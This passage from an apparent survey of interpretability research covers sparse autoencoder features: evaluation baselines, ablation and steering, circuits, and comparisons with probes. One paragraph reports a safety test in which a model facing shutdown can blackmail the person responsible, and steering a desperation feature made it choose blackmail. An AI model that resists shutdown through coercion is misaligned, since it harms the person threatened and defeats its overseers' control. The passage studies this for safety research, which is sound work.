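These results cast doubt on the tests, because a probing score of 0.72 doesn't validate a dictionary's directions if random directions score 0.69. The probing test is also too noisy to measure such a small gap reliably. Chanin ran SAEBench's version five times on one unchanged Gemma Scope dictionary and calculated that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. For a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five, the threshold is 0.004.

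Probing can also fail in the opposite way, by giving nearly every SAE a near-perfect score. On planted data, Chanin found that 16 features were enough to detect a single planted concept with over 99% accuracy in almost every trained SAE. Yet the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

In the deeper layers, the baselines match the trained SAE on the editing test because the trained SAE itself barely succeeds. The score averages whether the target fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51.

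The results are much weaker evidence about the dictionaries, because two dictionaries can get the same score and contain different features. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons with three random seeds each. The fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-feature probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With so few seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equal performance. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

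The baseline results weaken the argument that a dictionary must have found the model's concepts if it passes the standard tests, but they do not show that it has failed to find them. They also do not refute a well-tested claim about a particular feature, because average scores over a whole dictionary are weak evidence about any one feature. For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each test.

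### Randomly initialised language models

Freezing parts of an SAE leaves the language model's own learning intact. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. There were four versions besides the trained model:

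- The model as it was before any training.
- A model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- The same, except that the model keeps its trained token embeddings (the starting vectors for each token) and its final output matrix.
- A control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time it occurs.

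The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored their automated descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The researchers also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two smaller models, and the overall pattern did not change.

The similarity was weaker in small models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models grew. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are already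 sparse, with any given word or topic absent from most text. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in this way.

### Structure from the text itself

How can a model that has learned nothing yield features with accurate labels? One explanation is that the sparse structure is already in the input and survives the random weights. Suppose the input vector x is a sum of directions w with sparse strengths a, as in the superposition hypothesis. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

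Wx = a₁(Ww₁) + a₂(Ww₂) + … + aₙ(Wwₙ)

The directions have changed, but their strengths are the same and just as sparse, so an SAE can still look for the new directions. In the control, a word has no consistent vector, so it has no direction for an SAE to find.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which may add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks and trained SAEs on the outputs. The SAEs compressed the outputs almost as well when the inputs were pure noise as when they were sparse sums. Heap and colleagues leave open whether sparsity in the inputs or sparsity added by the network matters more in a full transformer.

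Feature labels in an untrained model can be accurate without being evidence that the model has learned anything. For example, one feature from an untrained model fires on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". A description that names the word is accurate, but the feature is detecting a word that was already in the input.

Heap and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that would distinguish the trained models from the random ones. They used the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature, which is zero if the feature fires on only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to broader ideas. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

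Entropy is more informative when combined with description scores, because entropy alone doesn't measure quality. The noise control had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions. In the random versions of the largest model, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description scored. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens but still had accurate descriptions. One candidate for such a feature, at layer 8, fires on phrases about economic development and business.

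## Ablating and boosting features

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature's activation while the model runs and comparing the output with that of an unedited run. Setting the activation to zero or to its average is called ablation. Raising or lowering it to change the model's behaviour is called steering.

### How the edits work

Let h be an activation vector, z the list of all feature activations on it, and D the matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors. If z' is the edited list, the edit that keeps the error term is

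h' = h + D(z' − z)

When only one feature changes, this adds (new activation − old activation) × d to h, where d is the feature's decoder vector. The table shows the common edits for a feature with an average activation of 1, on one token where its activation is 5 and another where it is 0.

| Edit | Added to h where the activation is 5 | Added to h where the activation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −5d | nothing |
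| Set to the average | −4d | d |
| Clamp (fix) at 20 | 15d | 20d |
| Scale by 2 | 5d | nothing |
| Add 8 decoder vectors | 8d | 8d |

Clamping and adding can switch on an inactive feature, but scaling cannot. Adding also does not require the encoder. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes adding the decoder vector of an anger feature at a single token, "think", in the phrase "I think you're". This pushed the model towards angry completions more effectively than an earlier steering method.

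Keeping the error term separates the effect of an edit from the damage caused by imperfect reconstruction. Suppose h is (10, 2) and the SAE reconstructs it as (9, 3), so the error term is (1, −1). A feature with the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5 contributes (3, 4). Setting that activation to zero and keeping the error term gives (7, −2), which is h minus the feature's contribution. If the researcher passes on only the edited reconstruction, the model receives (6, −1), which differs from h by the reconstruction error as well.

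A null edit, which sets every feature to the value it already has, exposes this damage. With the error term kept, the edit returns (10, 2) and the model behaves as before. Without the error term, the model receives (9, 3) and its output may change. But Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that keeping the error term does not guarantee that the model could produce the edited vector by itself.

### SAE, transcoder and cross-layer features

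Removing a French feature from the residual stream can remove information that several layers supplied. For a transcoder, the same formula applies to the output of one MLP layer:

y' = MLP(x) + D(z' − z)

This removes only what that layer adds. If earlier layers have already written to the residual stream that the text is French, that information stays there, and the model may continue in French. The edit also keeps the error term, which is the part of the layer's output that the transcoder failed to predict.

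A feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to several layers, so ablating or boosting it requires changing the outputs of all those layers. In an earlier example, a feature with an activation of 4 contributed 1.2 to a later feature through its decoder vectors for three layers. Removing only its contribution through the first layer would take away 0.4. Editing several layers can also count an effect twice, which Ameisen and colleagues avoided by holding the altered outputs fixed. The *circuit-tracer* library can run such edits, and its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

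### What a removal can show

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active feature to zero in turn. They measured how much each removal lowered the score of the right answer, "Sacramento", relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

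Templeton and colleagues then asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, an answer that begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This is good evidence that the model used the state to answer the first question, because features that merely accompanied mentions of Bryant should have behaved the same way both times. Templeton and colleagues admit that they somewhat cherry-picked the example. On some other prompts, the important features mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps.

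How strongly a feature activated was a poor predictor of its importance. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Across this prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, activation had a correlation of 0.12 with the effect of ablation. Attribution, which estimates that effect, had a correlation of 0.81. It multiplies a feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with the gradient of the score difference. One backward pass gives this estimate for every feature, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.

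A change after ablation suggests that the feature matters on that prompt, but a lack of change is harder to interpret. If either of two active features is enough to make a model answer "Paris", removing just one has no effect, although the model uses both. McGrath and colleagues, cited in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), found that normally idle parts of a language model can also take over when researchers disable an earlier part. Absorption creates another kind of backup, since deleting a "starts with S" feature leaves the same information in the feature for "short".

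Researchers call a feature necessary if switching it off changes the output, and sufficient if switching it on produces the output. Both terms apply only to the edit and the prompts tested. In the "Paris" example, each feature is necessary only when the other is off.

### The Golden Gate Bridge clamp

In the best-known boosting experiment, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature at every token to ten times the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data. Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic put the edited model online for 24 hours, and its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives examples of the replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it answered a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

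The clamp showed that this direction can control what the model writes about, but not that the model normally uses it this way, since no ordinary text produces such a value. Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature outside its observed range to get interesting results, perhaps because they changed only one feature, while related features normally fire together. With a feature at around 100 times its observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

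The feature's name is also doubtful at lower activation strengths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own automated rating classed a typical text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. Clamping therefore tested the feature at an extreme strength, where its name fits best.

Templeton and colleagues tested a code-error feature by both raising and lowering its value. Setting it to a large positive value on correct code made the model predict an error message. Setting it to a large negative value on code with a bug made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. The second edit comes closer to testing the feature's normal role because the feature is already active on the input, although a large negative value is still unnatural.

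### An edit through a dormant route

An edit can produce the right output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden value is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

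They use activation patching, which copies part of a hidden vector from a run on one input into a run on another. The table shows what happens when the network runs on input 1 and the researcher copies in different parts of the hidden vector from a run on input 5.

| Part copied | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
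| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch copies the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4 in the first value, so the patch raises each of the first two values by 2. The second value then adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output. The network behaves exactly as if the input were 5, although the third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1.

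Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2 model. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model prefers "Mary". Earlier research had traced how attention heads pass on information about the order of the two names and found no significant role for a nearby MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues trained a single direction in the space of that layer's 3,072 neuron activations so that patching it would reverse the preference. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

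The layer's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect it. Removing the part of the trained direction that lay in those disconnected dimensions cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. If the direction had captured a signal that the layer passes on, removing a part that cannot affect the output should have made little difference. In a similar check, a direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which fell from 140.7% to 127.5%.

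The interpretation is disputed. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their toy network, rotating the axes makes the mixed direction the "true" one and the other two the disconnected and dormant ones. They argue that the GPT-2 result can't be defended this way, because a suitable rotation there would have to combine activations from different parts of the model. Wu and colleagues have also challenged the dormant-pathway explanation.

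Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why editing part of a vector can have a larger effect than editing all of it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the other parts together have the opposite effect. The sum is exact in the toy network because the network is linear. Patching the whole vector there raises the output by 4, which is the sum of +4 from the mixed direction, +4 from the third value, and −4 from the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2.

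Training for a large effect tends to select such parts. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across 14 models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to maximize its effect. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore weak evidence by itself, and they recommend comparing it with the effect of patching the whole vector at the same place.

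SAE features are less exposed to this problem because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, not to find directions with large effects on the output. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and reports the one with the largest effect is also selecting for large effects. Clamping a feature to ten times its maximum also magnifies every component of its decoder vector, including any small dormant component that has no noticeable effect at ordinary strength.

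### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used interventions to find groups of features that contribute to a behaviour. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each feature and error term as a node, and looked for the nodes that help the model choose between singular and plural verbs.

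The prompts came in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A node's effect is the change in the gap between the model's scores for "are" and "is" when the node takes its value from the other prompt. Testing each node separately would take too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect by multiplying the change in the node's value by the gradient of that gap. This underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten steps between the two values.

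To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average and measured the remaining preference for the correct verb, m(C):

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the full model's preference and m(∅) is the preference with every node set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit scores 1 and the chosen circuit scores 2.5, the faithfulness is 0.5.

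Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage. Each error node counts as one node but is an entire vector, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In addition, many of the "neurons" were entries of output vectors, and Arora and colleagues later showed that this choice makes neuron circuits look much larger than necessary.

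Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Removing only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error term in place, so it is unlikely that the error terms alone produced this ability. However, the circuit they interpreted in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

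In their second experiment, the researchers removed an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 to be unrelated to profession, and set those to zero.

| Accuracy on balanced data | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
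|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier labels least accurately. The researchers chose the features without using balanced data, so the result tests their labels for the features. If those labels had been wrong, removing the features should have made the classifier worse at identifying professions or left it still relying on gender. Removing 55 features chosen by their measured effect on gender predictions gave the same 88.5% accuracy on professions.

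### Features that predict wrong answers

A feature can predict a model's mistakes without causing them. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They looked for SAE features whose activity predicted wrong or uncertain answers, then discarded those that mostly tracked the prompt's wording, the order or letters of the options, or the topic. A further check of how features pushed the answer scores left 55 of more than 81,000 candidates.

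For each feature, they took up to ten test prompts on which it was most active. They set the feature to zero, set it to its average, and raised it by one, two and four standard deviations. As a control, they made the same edits to randomly chosen active features. They measured the change in the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| Tokens edited | Features | Number of edits | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
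|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Selected | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Question | Random | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Options | Selected | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Options | Random | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Last token of prompt | Selected | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Last token of prompt | Random | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |

On question and option tokens together, the selected features moved the margin by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random features. They also corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. Both differences are statistically reliable, so the selected features have somewhat more influence. But they made 36 correct answers wrong and corrected only 35 wrong ones, and at the last token the random features moved the margin more.

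The effects also sometimes changed direction when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. A real "wrong answer" feature should push the same way in each version of a question, so the selected features more likely reflect competition between answers in a particular context.

A large effect on the margin can mislead. Features from an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations, moved the margin by 1.76 on average at the last token, over ten times as much as the selected features did there. Yet they did not correct errors at a detectably higher rate, and 95.5% of them failed the filter for irrelevant cues such as wording and option order. They also fired far more often than the other features, so the comparison was between edits of dissimilar features.

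### Two "green" features

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary results on features that look alike but affect the model differently. Their first example is the question "What is the color of grass?", which the model answers with "Green". Two CLT features, A and B, from similar middle layers fire on the same token of this prompt. Both activate most strongly on text about green in code, and both directly promote words related to green. Inhibiting A leaves the answer unchanged, but inhibiting B changes it to "Red".

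To explain the difference, the researchers looked at which later features each one influences. They measured influence with a method they call TWERA, which weights the fixed connections between features by how often and how strongly the features are active together.

Feature A mainly connects to features for hex colour codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Feature A does affect the model's answers, but the first prompt did not require a hex code.

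They then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they scaled it by a negative number. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and placed the right one in each position twice to cancel any effect of order. The score is the normalised rank of the right feature:

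(predicted rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| Information given for each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted output words | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Examples alone were little better than guessing. Downstream features helped noticeably, but output words hardly helped. The best score, 0.355, is still modest. In a group of four, it means an average rank of about 2.1, compared with 2.4 for examples alone and 2.5 for guessing. The researchers chose groups whose members looked alike, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary labels are misleading. Ten groups are also too few to measure the improvement precisely.

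The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the situation as a test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only that one made the model choose blackmail when added. The connections therefore helped identify which feature can produce the behaviour. To show that the feature normally causes blackmail, the researchers would need to remove it in runs where the model resorts to blackmail without steering.

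### Controls for an intervention

A sound experiment needs comparisons that rule out simpler explanations for the result:

- A random direction of equal size shows how much any disturbance changes the output. Removing a feature with an activation of 5 and a decoder vector of length 1 moves h by 5 units, so the control should also move it by 5. Random active features are a useful second control, because the model may ignore most random directions. In the multiple-choice study, they produced 78% as large a shift on question and option tokens as the selected features did.
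- Realistic values keep the edited vector close to those the model normally produces. A value copied from another prompt is safer than an invented one, although a feature can still be unnatural if the features that usually accompany it are off.
- Several strengths show whether the effect appears at ordinary activations and grows steadily. In the multiple-choice study, the size of the margin change rose at every step for only 51.8% of pairs of a feature and a prompt.
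- Side effects show whether the edit is specific. If inhibiting a "green" feature also disrupts grammar or the answers to unrelated questions, the change from "Green" to "Red" is weak evidence about green.

When ablating a feature has no effect, ablating related features together can reveal whether another feature was compensating for it. If the ablation does change the output, researchers can test whether the effect passes through a particular later feature by holding that feature at its original value. For example, if feature B affects the answer mainly through the "say green" feature, inhibiting B should change the answer much less while "say green" is held fixed.

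## Comparison with simpler methods on practical tasks

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, and someone still has to name its features and test the names. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task and the alternatives. Researchers can detect a concept they can already describe, such as harmful intent, by training a probe on labelled examples. They can steer a model towards a known behaviour by asking for it in the prompt. When they want to discover something nobody has specified, they have no labels to train on and no behaviour to ask for, so the alternatives to SAEs are weaker.

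### Detecting a known concept

SAEs could plausibly help with detection. A probe on the original activation vector must fit thousands of weights, one per entry, and with few or unreliable examples it may fit chance patterns in the data. If one SAE feature already represents the concept, a probe on the features needs only a few weights. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page.

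They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the activation vector of the last token. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on those alone. They also trained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on the original vector. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

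With several SAEs and many settings to try, some SAE probe will score best on almost any test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method for each task by its performance on separate validation data, and compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

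SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain at any of the harder settings, where SAEs should have had an advantage. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

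Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They used the whole prompt instead of the last token, taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes in this comparison still saw only the last token. The researchers therefore trained a probe that could also use every token:

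score = w₁(x₁ · v) + w₂(x₂ · v) + … + w_T(x_T · v)

Here x₁ to x_T are the activation vectors of the T tokens, v is a learned direction for the concept, and the weights w are positive, add up to 1, and depend on a second learned direction that picks out the relevant tokens. When this probe was included in the baselines, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. A follow-up post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes a recurring pattern in which the researchers were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and the improvements disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

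Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones on these tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect dictionary might help a probe only a little, so these results are better evidence about how useful SAEs are for classification than about whether their features are real.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a single practical task, detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Others quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. A second test set, drawn from different sources, contained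 jailbreaks and innocent requests that the probes had not seen in training.

An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the original kind of data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE feature fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features did, but they performed distinctly worse on the shifted data, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

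Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on shifted data. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that helped the probe generalise. This loss can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of the probes trained on a few features fell further. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the features needed.

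The team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority because of this and parallel work on probing, steering and unlearning. They were concerned by how hard it had been for anyone to find a convincing case where SAEs beat a good baseline, and did not think one failed task alone would justify the change. They had similar doubts about transcoders and crosscoders, but still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

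### Detection and steering on one benchmark

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on detection and steering, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 chat models. It took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. A language model wrote each concept's 144 training examples for less than a cent.

For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while an answer with a zero on any rating, such as a fluent one that ignores the concept, scores 0.

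| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to find or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes small added weight matrices | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtracts the average vector without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
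| SAE | Uses the feature that has the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE with examples | Uses the feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to separate the examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on how often each word occurs | 0.914 | – |

Most of the SAE's deficit in detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature using the training examples instead of its label, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same dictionary. Counting words still did about as well, which suggests that these concepts were easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

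The same change did not improve steering. The difference between detection and steering is even clearer for the linear probe, which had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores. A direction can separate two groups of texts without being one that later layers use to produce such texts.

Prompting's lead is unsurprising because developers train chat models to follow instructions. A prompt can't show which internal variables the model uses, so prompting's lead is weak evidence about SAEs' value as a research tool. Comparing SAEs with difference of means is more informative because both methods add a single vector to the residual stream. Difference of means had a moderate lead, beating the SAE on 58.7% of concepts on average.

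### Controlling the output language

The gap was much larger in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score combines the share of answers in the right language with their relevance to the question, again by a harmonic mean. On the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the averages out of 100 were:

| Method | Score |
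|---|---|
| Difference of means in the residual stream | 84.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Asking in English for the target language | 67.7 |
| Linear probe direction | 48.6 |
| Difference of means in SAE features | 42.3 |

Difference of means was not the best method for every language. For Maltese it scored 15.6, compared with 68.7 for the English instruction, and for Georgian it scored 32.9, compared with 80.3.

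The SAE version averages the feature activations for each language, subtracts one average from the other, and decodes the result. Because decoding is linear, this gives the difference between the two languages' average reconstructions, up to a change of scale. The plain method's vector also includes the difference between the average error terms. If everything else were equal, a drop of 42 points would mean that the error terms contained much of what controls the output language.

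The two methods differed in more than the use of an SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the plain method steered at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25, because the researchers selected the best setting for each and had SAEs for only some layers. Both used a nominal strength of 5, but the lengths of the final steering vectors may have differed. The plain method scales the steering vector itself to length 5, whereas the SAE version scales the list of feature activations and then decodes it, so the final length depends on how the decoder vectors overlap. The benchmark therefore shows that one complete method beat another, but it does not isolate the dictionary as the cause.

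### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong features, because it chose them by the inputs that activate them rather than by their effect on the model's output. When they amplified a feature that activates on "primary", the model began repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature that promotes the word "hair", but is activated by other words, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

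Their test needs no labelled data. They amplify a feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," check whether the words its decoder vector promotes become likely, and discard features with low scores. The table gives AxBench steering scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
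| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter helps, but it doesn't account for the whole improvement. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the rise appeared in the rerun before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. If so, scores from separate runs are hard to compare, and the rival methods' scores all come from the original run. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose feature fails the test, while the rivals' averages cover all 500. The result supports using SAEs to steer when a suitable feature exists, but not as an equal substitute for a method that works on any concept a user names.

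Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, made the labels more reliable by matching features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 matches per forum, after checking that each tag had enough posts and that the feature affected the output. For several forums, steering then scored about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but still below prompting. Prompting also improved on these concepts, which suggests that they were easier. The researchers again chose concepts to fit features that worked, whereas a user usually starts with the concept. But most of the benefit remained when they stopped checking whether features affected the output, so features with well-tested labels may affect the model more often than AxBench suggested.

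Using several features may also help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not always the best for steering, and that related features produced by splitting can work about as well. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, written for the 2024 launch of a steering interface, reports that when several features had similar triggers, strengthening one usually worked, but suppressing a behaviour often required editing more than one.

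Gains can also come from parts of the method other than the dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which amplifying refusal features on every input damaged unrelated abilities. They also cite later methods that first decide whether to intervene. An improvement that comes from deciding when to intervene is not evidence that the features are better. In another study they review, editing sentiment features raised the F1 score on film reviews by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 points with another.

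### Discovering what nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these disappointing results all come from tests in which researchers supplied the concept and used the SAE to act on it. They say SAEs are more useful when the concept is the answer, as when a researcher wants to find out what makes people click on a headline. Such a concept is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, and it may be a familiar one, such as surprise.

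In the headline example, researchers train an SAE on representations of the headlines, look for features that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. The candidate features include protests, economic inequality and "how to" instructions. For speeches in the US Congress, the same method produces candidates such as criticism of Congress for inaction. Peng and colleagues also count circuit tracing as discovery, because researchers train the dictionary without specifying which intermediate concepts a model uses when it adds numbers or plans a line of verse.

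A probe can't discover new concepts, because it has to be trained on a concept someone has already chosen. In AxBench, the list of concepts for the supervised methods came from an SAE.

The best direct evidence comes from the two teams whose probing results were negative. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, then saw that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before their main comparison, and the removal probably helped the ordinary probe more than the SAE.

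Kantamneni and colleagues found two faults of this kind:

- In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that fires mainly on full stops had an AUC of 0.82. AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and human texts with a space.
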